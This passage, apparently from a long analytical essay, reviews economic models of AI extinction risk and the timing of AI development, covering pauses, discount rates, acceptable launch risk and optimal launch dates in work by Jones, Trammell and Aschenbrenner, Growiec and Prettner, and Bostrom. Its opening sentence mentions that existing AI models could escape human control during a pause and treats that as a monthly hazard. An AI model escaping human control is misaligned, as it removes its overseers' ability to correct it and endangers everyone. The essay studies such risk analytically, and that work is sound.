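AI itself can be dangerous during the wait, because existing models could still escape human control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* quantifies this danger over the roughly 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything.

The model uses cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added together. A total of $H$ gives a probability of catastrophe of $1-e^{-H}$. In the model, another month of waiting has a value of

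$$mA-w,$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge that people gain in a month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard from the existing model. At the beginning, $m$ is 0.086, $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is 0.00235, so a short pause removes cumulative hazard at a rate of 0.117 a month.

A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard during the wait but lowers the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the model's value for the productivity of safety research is set to match them, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work this well. If safety research produced no knowledge, the pause would only add hazard.

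By month 15.9 of the 18, a further pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and most of the later danger has passed. A year-long pause with extra safety research normally works best at the start. If stronger models make that research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the best time is month 9.2. These dates are the same whether the original risk is 75% or much lower, because changing the overall level of danger scales the benefits and harms of a pause equally.

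Suppose a one-year wait carries the same cumulative hazard as the ten-year example, 0.018, and a successful launch ends nearly all later danger. At $\rho = 0.1\%$, the wait must then lower launch risk by 1.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the background hazard were 0.01%, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough. So even a short pause can need a large safety gain to justify it if the models already in use are dangerous.

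### Whether the danger ever passes

A constant hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity can have a positive chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough for cumulative hazard to remain finite. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and falls by 1% of its current level each year, cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2, and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. But if the hazard takes 100 years to halve, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before, extinction is still certain.

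In the basic model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster growth means humanity spends fewer years at each level and so accumulates less risk there. If the hazard is on course to fall far enough, faster growth raises the chance of long-term survival. If it isn't, a temporary burst of growth makes no difference, because extinction is certain either way. Permanently faster growth, however, can sometimes make long-term survival possible. Stopping growth forever is never safe in this model, because humanity stays at a level where the hazard is positive.

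Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower at first, but people would again have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the century's other dangers. In slides for a January 2025 economics conference, they add that people concerned with the short term may still have a reason to slow technology, because faster growth can bring a dangerous period closer even when it improves humanity's chance of getting through it.

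The basic model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, but the version with policy does. In that version, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share on safety. The hazard can then rise for a while and later fall towards zero.

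This requires utility to be curved enough. At a curvature of 2, doubling people's consumption halves the welfare they lose by giving up 1% of it, while at a curvature of 1 the loss stays the same however rich they become. The curvature that made the wealth from AI less valuable in the ten-year example therefore also makes rich societies more willing to pay for safety.

These results don't settle whether to delay AI. They concern faster or slower progress in every technology at once, whereas a delay to AI might leave biotechnology advancing at full speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, and faster technology gets ahead of it and turns a chance of a long future into certain extinction. Changing the date of each risky experiment leaves the total risk the same if its chance of killing everyone is fixed, but a delay to AI is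 meant to lower that chance.

In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, slower growth makes humanity poorer and less safe.

People who expect the hazard to fall to near zero think technology will provide lasting protection. Cheap sensors could detect new pathogens early, settlements beyond Earth could survive a disaster here, and reliable AI could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction. People who expect the hazard to stay positive reply that old weapons don't disappear, each generation invents new ones, and more people gain access to weapons as they become cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, acknowledge that people who believe today's danger is temporary have mostly asserted this without a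 strong defence.

The value of the future depends greatly on whether the hazard stays constant or falls. With two units of welfare a year and no pure time preference, a constant hazard of 0.2% a year makes the future worth 1,000 units. If the hazard starts at 0.2% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the future's value is infinite. With a pure time preference of $\rho = 0.1\%$ a year, the future is worth 667 units if the hazard is constant and 1,669 if it falls.

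An appraiser who is unsure of the hazard should average these values rather than the hazards. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard after launch is zero or stays at 0.2% forever. At $\rho = 0.1\%$, the expected value is halfway between 2,000 and 667 units, or 1,333. Using the average hazard of 0.1% would give only 1,000. The gap in the estimated chance of survival grows over time. After 5,000 years, humanity has at least a 50% chance of still existing, but the average hazard implies a chance of less than 1%.

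The case for delay also depends on why the hazard falls. With a hazard of 0.2% today and $\rho = 0.1\%$, a ten-year wait must lower launch risk by 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile if the hazard never falls. If the hazard falls to 0.01% only when AI succeeds, the wait must lower launch risk by 2.2 points. But if better public health and diplomacy would lower the hazard to 0.01% in ten years whether or not anyone launches AI, about 0.4 points is enough, because waiting doesn't prolong the danger.

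## How the rate moves the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones looks for the acceptable risk, the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI still gives more expected welfare than never adopting it. In his simpler model, the discount rate doesn't affect this risk. In the model that includes births and deaths, lowering the rate can cut the acceptable risk to 3% or raise it to 91%, depending on whether AI also makes people live longer.

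### Why the rate cancels in the simple model

A planner chooses how many years, $T$, to run AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate $g$ and carries a risk $\lambda$ of killing everyone. (Jones writes this yearly risk as δ, the letter he later uses for launch risk.) The years only measure how intensively people use AI, because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If people survive, they consume the same amount every year from then on. With $N$ people, expected welfare is

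$$e^{-\lambda T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u(c_0e^{gT}).$$

One more year of use adds growth worth $\frac{N}{\rho}\,g\,u'(c)\,c$ and risks lives worth $\frac{N}{\rho}\,\lambda\,u(c)$. Both contain $N/\rho$, so the population and the discount rate cancel. The planner stops when

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\lambda},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, about six today. Jones gives these results for 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%:

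| Curvature | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, $g/\lambda$ is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns AI on, whatever the curvature. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

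A planner with a pure time preference of 0.1% and one with 5% would make the same choices, because the gain and the loss both start today and last forever. The rate also cancelled in the ten-year example's comparison of an immediate launch with a permanent ban. With a delay, the rate no longer cancels, because the ordinary years of waiting come first and the gamble comes $D$ years later, with a weight of $e^{-\rho D}$.

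### Growth without AI

The cancellation also requires consumption to stand still whenever AI is off. Online discussions of the paper have dropped this assumption and let the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI. They also let the growth and the risk from AI arrive year by year. Spreading them out makes no difference by itself, but ordinary growth brings the discount rate back. With logarithmic utility and ordinary growth $g_0$, the planner now stops when

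$$v(c)+\frac{g_0}{\rho}=\frac{g-g_0}{\lambda}.$$

AI now adds only the difference between the two growth rates. Extinction destroys more than before because it also takes away the growth people would have had without AI. That growth is worth $g_0/\rho$, so a more patient planner has more to lose. With 10% growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner runs AI for 15 years at $\rho = 4\%$, for 10 years at 2%, and not at all at 1%, compared with 40 years at every rate in Jones's version. With a curvature of 2, the planner doesn't use AI at any rate below 7%, compared with 4.5 years of use in Jones's version.

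Suppose the planner in the same set-up can wait six months for safety work before running AI, that AI would raise growth to 30%, and that utility is logarithmic. At $\rho = 1\%$, the wait breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.996%. At $\rho = 4\%$, the risk must fall to 0.976%, a reduction about six times as large. Both reductions are small because the planner then runs AI for around 70 years, with roughly an even chance of extinction over that time, and the lower risk applies in each of those years.

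### The model with births and deaths

Jones's richer model has a single launch risk $p$, which people face at the moment of adoption. If they survive, consumption grows faster and fewer people may die each year. The population grows at the birth rate $b$ minus the death rate $m$. The planner adds up everyone's welfare, so population growth again lowers the effective discount rate, which is

$$R=\rho-b+m.$$

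At a curvature of 2, where yearly welfare is $7-1/c$, total welfare per person alive today is

$$U(g,m)=\int_0^\infty e^{-Rt}\left(7-e^{-gt}\right)dt=\frac{7}{R}-\frac{1}{R+g}.$$

The first term is what people would get if they were always at the ceiling of welfare. The second is what they lose while they are still growing towards it. The planner adopts AI if $(1-p)$ times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the acceptable risk is

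$$p^*=1-\frac{U(g_0,m_0)}{U(g_{AI},m_{AI})}.$$

Jones assumes that $\rho-b$ is 1%. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The effective rate is then 2%, and welfare without AI is $350-25=325$ units. With 10% growth, welfare is $350-8.3=341.7$ units. The gain is about 5%, so the planner accepts a launch risk of at most 4.9%.

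If AI also halves the death rate, people live 200 years on average and the effective rate falls to 1.5%. Welfare with AI rises to 458 units, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29%. Jones's full results are:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
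| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than going from 10% growth to unlimited consumption on the first day.

### Why a lower rate can raise the acceptable risk

Without any effect on deaths, unlimited consumption at a curvature of 2 gives an acceptable risk of

$$p^*=\frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{R}{R+g_0}.$$

The acceptable extinction risk falls to zero as the effective discount rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility, so AI only gets them there sooner. A patient planner puts little value on getting there early but a great deal on avoiding extinction, which destroys every later year. Even an extremely impatient planner never accepts a risk above one in seven.

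When AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate has the opposite effect. Jones gives the acceptable risks for $\rho-b$ of 1% and −0.45%. The other two rows of this table use his formula with other rates, again assuming a curvature of 2 and unlimited consumption.

| ρ − b | Effective rate without AI | Effective rate if AI halves deaths | Acceptable risk, deaths unchanged | Acceptable risk, deaths halved |
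|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.45% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Halving deaths always lowers the effective rate with AI by half a percentage point, but the effect on welfare grows as that rate, which is the denominator, approaches zero. Going from 2% to 1.5% makes a permanent stream of welfare a third more valuable, while going from 0.55% to 0.05% makes it eleven times as valuable. In the second case, welfare is 14,000 units with AI and 1,234 without it, so the planner would accept a 91% chance of killing everyone for a 9% chance of the larger future. Higher curvature barely reduces the acceptable risk, which is still 91.0% at a curvature of 3.

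### Whether the result comes from population growth

Jones himself raises the worry that his model holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die the population grows faster forever. Suppose the birth rate is 1%, which keeps the population constant without AI. Then $\rho-b=-0.45\%$ means a pure time preference of 0.55%, and halving deaths makes the population grow by 0.5% a year. Half of the 14,000 units come more than 1,386 years from now, when the population would have grown from 8 billion to more than 8 trillion.

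He replies with an example in which the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed time, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy doubles the eventual population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. He concludes that permanent population growth isn't important to the result. But 50% is much lower than 91%, and the population in his example still doubles. The next table separates these effects. It assumes that AI halves deaths and brings unlimited consumption, with a curvature of 2.

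| Assumption about births | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rate stays at 1%, so the population grows forever | 30.4% | 91.2% | any risk below 100% |
| Number of births stays the same, so the population doubles | 22.6% | 34.3% | 45.8% |
| Births fall with deaths, so the population stays constant | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Only people now alive count | 23.8% | 36.5% | 48.2% |

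Without permanent population growth, the extreme figures disappear but the reversal remains. If the population stays constant, the reversal disappears too, because the planner counts life-years and values one 200-year life the same as two 100-year lives. In Jones's formula, a fall in deaths is worth exactly as much as an equal rise in births.

The last row gives the better defence of his result. People now alive gain from living longer whether or not anyone is born later, and the less they discount their own old age, the more risk they should accept to reach it. Even with no discounting, they would accept a risk of at most 52%. An appraiser who reports 90% is therefore relying mainly on the welfare of the additional people in a larger population.

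The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects to the fixed birth rate, arguing that an AI that can double lifespans could surely change the number of births too. In the formula, acceptable risk rises linearly with the population growth that AI brings, so a large enough increase would justify any risk. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%. A planner who would take such a risk once might take it again, and harsimony warns that repeating the decision ensures ruin. Accepting a 30% risk five times leaves a 17% chance of survival.

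As a remedy, harsimony values each doubling of the population equally, which lowers the acceptable risk to 36%. A more strongly curved version lowers it to 8%. But the derivation for equal doublings is flawed because it sets today's population to one. The logarithm of one is zero, so the derivation gives no weight to people now alive. With a starting population of 8 billion instead, a pure time preference of 3%, unlimited consumption and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk is about 10%.

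### What an acceptable risk implies for a delay

Jones leaves delay out of his calculations. He notes in his conclusion that it may be best to wait until people can make AI safer, and that his cutoffs apply once they can lower the risk no further. A planner can therefore accept a high risk and still have a strong case for waiting. For example, if launch risk today is 90%, the planner who accepts 91% does better by launching now than by never launching. But waiting ten years is better than launching now if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points, because only a tenth of the future's value is at stake in the lost decade and nearly all of it depends on surviving the launch.

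With a launch risk of 10%, as in the ten-year example, Jones's model gives these required reductions for a ten-year wait:

| Assumption about births | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate stays at 1% | 5.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Number of births stays the same | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |

The lower rate favours waiting in both rows, even though it also raises the acceptable risk, but it strengthens the case for waiting much less when the population grows forever. Ten more years of today's death rate leave every later generation about 5% smaller than it would have been, so the loss continues long after the delay has ended. A lower rate can't make that loss small compared with the value of the future, because the loss grows as that value grows. An appraiser who assumes a constant birth rate should therefore expect a low discount rate to strengthen the case for delay less than it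 did in the original example.

### The planner in "The Economics of p(doom)"

Growiec and Prettner also compare adopting AI with doing without it, for rates of pure time preference from 0.2% to 5%. Annual growth is 1.75% without AI and, in the results below, 30% with it. The last column covers a different case, in which AI is certain to kill everyone at a known later date.

| Pure time preference | Acceptable immediate risk, curvature 1 | Acceptable immediate risk, curvature 1.5 | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, curvature 1.5 |
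|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.080% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | 0.217% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45.4% | 0.280% | 196 years |
| 5% | 33.7% | 0.278% | 118 years |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their figures clearly show this at a curvature of 1, but mostly show the opposite at 1.5, the value they prefer.

With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is

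$$p^*=\frac{g_{AI}-g_0}{\rho L+g_{AI}},$$

where $L$ is today's yearly welfare. The gap between life with AI and life without it widens every year, so the distant future contains most of the gain. Lowering $\rho$ gives that gap more weight. At a curvature of 1.5, welfare has a ceiling and both paths approach it, so the gap eventually closes. A patient planner then gives more weight to the centuries in which AI makes little difference to anyone who is alive. Jones's results without lower mortality follow the same logic.

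The percentages at 1.5 depend heavily on the model's very high value of life, so the direction in which the discount rate moves them is more useful than their size.

Discounting makes the planner more willing to accept extinction that comes later, as one would expect. At a 3% discount rate, welfare 196 years from now has about 0.28% of the weight of welfare today, which matches the acceptable immediate risk. Losing everything after that date is therefore about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today.

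The timing of the danger matters just as much for the share of consumption the planner would give up to avoid it. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 98% of consumption every year at a 1% discount rate, and still 81% at a 5% rate. Preventing certain extinction in 100 years is worth 92% of consumption at a 3% rate, but only 27% at a 5% rate. An appraiser who applies a high rate to AI risk therefore needs to say when the danger would arrive.

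### Discounting in Jones's later work

Jones's 2025 model of spending against AI risk uses a discount rate of 1% a year. When only people now alive count, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. The discount rate has little effect on this result. Solving his equation at other rates, with everything else unchanged, gives 16.9% at zero, 13.6% at 3% and 9.1% at 7%. As in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the rate affects only the ten years before the danger, because the value of a remaining life is a fixed sum and the baseline contains no later generations. Other extinction risks would also enter through the discount factor, but Jones expects them to make little difference if they are small.

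Uncertainty about the extinction risk and how well spending reduces it matters more than the discount rate. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the extinction risk from zero to 2%, along with the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time until the danger. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

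Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to doubt that the gains and dangers of AI would arrive together, as they do in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones that people still have to do limit output, so growth cannot rise much until machines can do nearly all the tasks. Serious harm could come earlier, because damaging a single task can be enough to cause it. For example, someone could use an AI that excels only at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

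This timing makes a high discount rate count against adoption. Suppose people face the launch risk today, but unlimited consumption and lower mortality arrive 20 years later instead of immediately. At a curvature of 2, the delay lowers the acceptable risk from 20.8% to 9.3% when $\rho-b$ is 3%, and from 30.4% to 21.6% when it is 1%. When $\rho-b$ is −0.45%, the acceptable risk barely changes, from 91.2% to 90.3%.

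## Finding the best launch date in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* looks for the best length of delay, whereas the ten-year example takes the length as given. A higher discount rate favours a later launch if AI mainly makes lives longer, and an earlier one if AI improves each year of life enough.

### How the rule works

The model counts only people alive now. Before launch, each of them has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year ($m_0 = 0.025$), so they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, the annual chance of dying falls to 1 in 1,400 ($m_1 \approx 0.0007$), roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Launch risk falls at a continuous rate $s$. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $s$ is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105.

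A year of life has quality $q_0$ before launch and $q_1$ after it. For someone who is alive at a successful launch, the rest of life is then worth

$$V=\frac{q_1}{m_1+\rho}.$$

Now compare launching today, at risk $p$, with launching slightly later. While people wait, they gain ordinary life at a rate of $q_0$ a year. Launch risk falls by $sp$ a year, which is worth $spV$. On the other side, some people die before the launch, and everyone else gets its benefits later. The launch's expected value, $(1-p)V$, therefore shrinks at a rate of $m_0+\rho$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

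$$q_0+spV>(m_0+\rho)(1-p)V.$$

The two sides are equal when launch risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{(m_0+\rho)-\frac{q_0}{q_1}(m_1+\rho)}{m_0+\rho+s}.$$

This is a rearrangement of Bostrom's threshold. If today's risk $p_0$ is at or below $p^*$, people should launch now. Otherwise they should wait $\frac{1}{s}\ln(p_0/p^*)$ years. If the risk never falls, waiting is never worthwhile for its own sake, and the only choice is whether to launch now or never.

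### When AI only lengthens life

If life is no better after launch than before, the threshold simplifies to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\rho+s}.$$

The discount rate appears only in the denominator, so a higher rate always lowers the threshold and postpones the launch. With 10% yearly safety progress and no discounting, the threshold is $0.0243/0.1304$, or 18.6%. A launch risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in about eight months. At a 3% discount rate, the threshold is 15.1% and the best wait is 2.6 years.

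Discounting makes the best launch date later because it reduces the gain from a successful launch. Without discounting, a successful launch extends a person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years are worth only 33 years today, while the 40 are worth 18. A person who dies in the launch still loses most of those 18 years, but a person who survives gains much less than they would without discounting.

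Unlike in the ten-year example, the discount rate here also affects the choice between launching now and never launching, because the benefits are extra years of life, most of which come decades later. Without discounting, people should prefer launching now if the launch risk is below 97%. That threshold falls to 44% at a 3% discount rate and 32% at 5%.

Bostrom's tables give the best wait, in years, for many combinations of risk and safety progress. Some of them depend heavily on the discount rate and others hardly at all:

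| Launch risk today and yearly safety progress | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 20% risk, 50% progress | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 80% risk, 1% progress | 14.3 | 49.7 | 75.8 | 102.5 |

When safety work halves the risk every year, that progress determines the best launch date, and a few percentage points of discounting make almost no difference. Discounting matters most when the risk is high and falls slowly. In the last row, raising the rate from zero to 3% adds more than 60 years to the wait. By the launch date, 85% of the people the model counts would have died. Waiting is still best for them in the model because, at 3%, the centuries of life they might have gained are worth little.

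The published undiscounted table has an error. For 1% progress, it lists a wait of 14.3 years at both 80% and 95% risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years at 95%.

Missing the best launch date by a year or two also makes little difference, but missing it by a decade matters more. With 20% risk, 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 2.6 years, which is only about 1% better than launching today. Waiting ten years is about 4.5% worse than launching on the best date, or about 9% worse without discounting.

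### When AI also makes life better

Suppose that life after launch is twice as good, as in the ten-year example. Discounting now has the opposite effect, again with 10% yearly safety progress and 20% launch risk:

| Pure time preference | Launch at this risk, equal quality | Best wait | Launch at this risk, doubled quality | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 0.7 years | 18.9% | 0.5 years |
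| 1.5% | 16.7% | 1.7 years | 22.1% | none |
| 3% | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 24.7% | none |
| 5% | 13.5% | 3.8 years | 27.5% | none |

If the launch would double people's quality of life, they should launch immediately when their discount rate is above about 0.5%. The better life would begin on the day of the launch, so impatient people lose something they value highly with each year they wait.

There is a limit to how far better life can hurry the launch. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the threshold would rise only to

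$$\frac{m_0+\rho}{m_0+\rho+s},$$

which is 19% without discounting and 34% at a 3% rate. Bostrom explains that once the prize is large enough, ordinary life hardly counts, and what matters is the chance of reaching the prize at all. People then weigh the risk of dying in the launch against the risk of dying before it. The expression has the same form as Binder's rule, with individual mortality and impatience in place of the extinction hazard.

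The discount rate affects the threshold more as the quality of life after transformative AI rises. Without discounting, raising that quality from equal to life today to infinitely good increases the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. At a 3% discount rate, the same change more than doubles the threshold.

The ten-year example starts from a launch risk of 10%, which is below every threshold in the table. If safety progress is 10% a year and only people now alive count, launching at once is best at any of these discount rates. Faster safety progress could justify a short wait, but not ten years. Even a delay that removed all the launch risk would have to be shorter than 4.3 years without discounting, 3.6 years at 1% and 2.7 years at 3% to be worthwhile.

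### Where the effect of discounting reverses

Bostrom says that discounting hastens the launch once the improvement in quality is "sufficiently large", but gives no number. One follows from his formula. Differentiating $p^*$ with respect to $\rho$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0}=1+\frac{m_0-m_1}{s}.$$

A higher discount rate postpones the launch if AI improves life by less than this ratio and brings it forward if AI improves life by more. With 10% yearly safety progress the ratio is about 1.23, so AI has to make life only about 23% better for discounting to favour an earlier launch. The ratio is 3.4 with 1% progress and about 25 with 0.1%.

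The ratio comes from the case of someone so impatient that only the next moment matters. They launch if the expected quality of life just after a launch, $(1-p)q_1$, exceeds the quality now, $q_0$. Their threshold for $p$ is therefore $1-q_0/q_1$, which is zero if a launch leaves quality unchanged and 50% if it doubles quality. Raising the discount rate moves everyone else's threshold towards this one.

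With 10% progress and doubled quality, the threshold is 18.9% without discounting and rises towards 50% as the discount rate increases. With 1% progress, it is 70% without discounting, because waiting achieves so little, and falls towards 50%. At the switching ratio, the threshold and the launch date are the same at every discount rate.

In Bostrom's tables for doubled quality of life, a higher discount rate can shorten or lengthen the best wait. With 10% safety progress and 50% launch risk, the best wait falls from 7.7 years at a 1.5% rate to 6.7 at 3% and 5.7 at 5%. With 1% safety progress and 80% launch risk, it rises from 21.9 years to 27.1 and then 31.4 at the same rates. Predicting which way a higher discount rate moves the launch date therefore also requires estimates of how much better life would get and how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

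Bostrom overlooks this when he writes that people should generally prefer an earlier launch if they are old, sick or poor, or if they have high discount rates. Under his own formula, a high discount rate favors an earlier launch only above the switching ratio. His claim about age is much more reliable. With equal quality, no discounting and 10% progress, a person with ten years left should accept a launch risk of up to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 13%.

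The ten-year example has no individual deaths and the same extinction hazard before and after launch, so the switching ratio is exactly one. This is why a higher discount rate always made waiting look worse in that example. Jones's model has a related reversal in how much risk people should accept.

### People who dislike gambling with their lives

In the model so far, 1,400 years of life count as 35 times as good as 40 years. Few people value life this way. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

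Bostrom gives each further year of discounted, quality-adjusted life less weight than the one before. This adjustment resembles the curvature of utility in the Ramsey formula, but it applies to a person's whole remaining life instead of their yearly consumption. Studies of how people value longer lives suggest a curvature of about 0.15 to 0.35, much lower than economists use for money. Bostrom uses 0.26 as his main figure.

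With doubled quality, a 3% discount rate, 20% risk and 10% progress, adding curvature changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. The wait is about two months at the low end of the range and 1.9 years at the high end. Discounting has part of the same effect, because it reduces the value of a very long life before the curvature applies. An appraiser who raises the discount rate to reflect people's dislike of the gamble of launching, and then adds curvature, counts that dislike twice.

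### A pause once the technology is ready

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, the technology isn't ready and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. In the second, developers have the system but hold off on deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this pause, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with safety work.

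In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the technology is ready today. Launch risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. With doubled quality, a curvature of 0.26 and a 3% discount rate, the best pause is 1.3 years whether launch risk starts at 20% or 50%.

The two starting risks give the same answer because 1.3 years is when rapid progress ends. While safety work removes 25% of the risk each year, the simple formula (without curvature) gives a launch threshold of 11.6%, meaning that waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to that level. When progress drops to 5% a year, waiting becomes much less useful and the threshold rises to 37%. By that time, a starting risk of 20% has fallen to 10.5%, so there is no reason to wait longer.

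Bostrom reports results for this scenario only at a 3% discount rate. Applying the simple formula to each phase shows how much other rates would change them. If AI only lengthens life, the best pause starting from a 20% risk is 1.3 years at every rate from zero to 5%. If AI also doubles the quality of life, the best pause is 1.3 years without discounting, 11 months at 3% and four months at 5%. A higher rate can shorten the pause, but none of these rates justifies a pause that lasts into the period of slow progress.

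The two-phase model also suggests that people should try to reach the safety windfall sooner. In another scenario, the technology is five years away by default, and safety work meanwhile removes 10% of the risk each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan at a 3% discount rate is to develop the technology immediately, if that were possible, and launch after a 1.3-year pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this scenario, the advice to hurry through the first phase holds at any discount rate from zero to 5%, because the 10.5% risk at the end of the pause is below all the thresholds for 10% annual progress in the earlier table.

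This result depends on the safety windfall being real and on developers pausing to collect it. The rates of progress are assumed rather than measured. If competition forced an early launch, people would have given up several years of ordinary safety work and got little in return.

Researchers may also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this with tests that riskier systems fail more often. Researchers start out completely uncertain which of seven risk levels between 1% and 99% is correct. In the scenario where the technology is ready today, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. Choosing when to launch based on the test results then works better than fixing a date in advance.

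### When people live longer before the launch

The main reason to hurry in this model is that people die during the wait. If medicine greatly reduced those deaths without superintelligence, the discount rate would matter far more.

Suppose that mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, so that AI no longer lengthens life at all. The threshold becomes

$$p^*=\left(1-\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right)\frac{m_1+\rho}{m_1+\rho+s}.$$

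The switching ratio is now one, so discounting shortens the best wait if quality of life improves at all. Discounting has become almost the only reason to launch before the technology is very safe. With doubled quality of life, 20% risk and steady 10% progress, the best wait is 39 years without discounting, 11 years at a 1.5% discount rate, five years at 3% and two years at 5%.

Bostrom reports a similar pattern for the two-phase scenario in which the technology is ready today:

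| Launch risk when the technology is ready | Mortality stays at 1/40, ρ = 3% | Mortality falls to 1/1,400, ρ = 3% | Mortality falls to 1/1,400, ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

When the initial risk is 20%, near-immortality before the launch doesn't change the best pause at a 3% discount rate, but makes it almost four times as long at 1.5%. The 3% discount rate is higher than the old death rate of 2.5%, so removing nearly all deaths removes less than half of the pressure to launch.

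A medical advance could change the best launch date before it arrived. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then give them about the same chance of dying before launch as waiting less than ten years does today.

Bostrom thinks mortality is more likely to rise than fall in the short run. New drugs need long trials, while AI systems slightly weaker than superintelligence could soon help people make biological weapons or start wars. If yearly mortality doubled to 1 in 20 when superintelligence became ready to launch, the best pause for an initial catastrophe risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

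### How a delay can go on forever

With a constant discount rate, rerunning the model every year doesn't postpone the launch forever, as a LessWrong commenter worried it might. The threshold is the same every year while launch risk keeps falling, so after one year a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait rather than another three-year wait.

Under hyperbolic discounting, people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, so they may postpone the launch every time the chosen date arrives. Bostrom compares this to someone who has resolved to go swimming but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Explaining that hesitation with a constant discount rate would require a rate of about 50% a minute, which would be absurd for any other decision.

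A series of delays that each look slightly better than launching can leave people with the worst outcome, which is never launching. Suppose that AI only lengthens life, launch risk stays at 20%, and people discount at 3% and also give everything beyond the next 12 months only a fifth of its usual weight. Launching today is then worth 5.84 discounted years of life to them, launching in a year is worth 5.90, and never launching is worth 4.41, so they decide to wait a year. When next year comes, they face the same values and postpone again, and so they never launch. If life after launch were twice as good, they would launch immediately.

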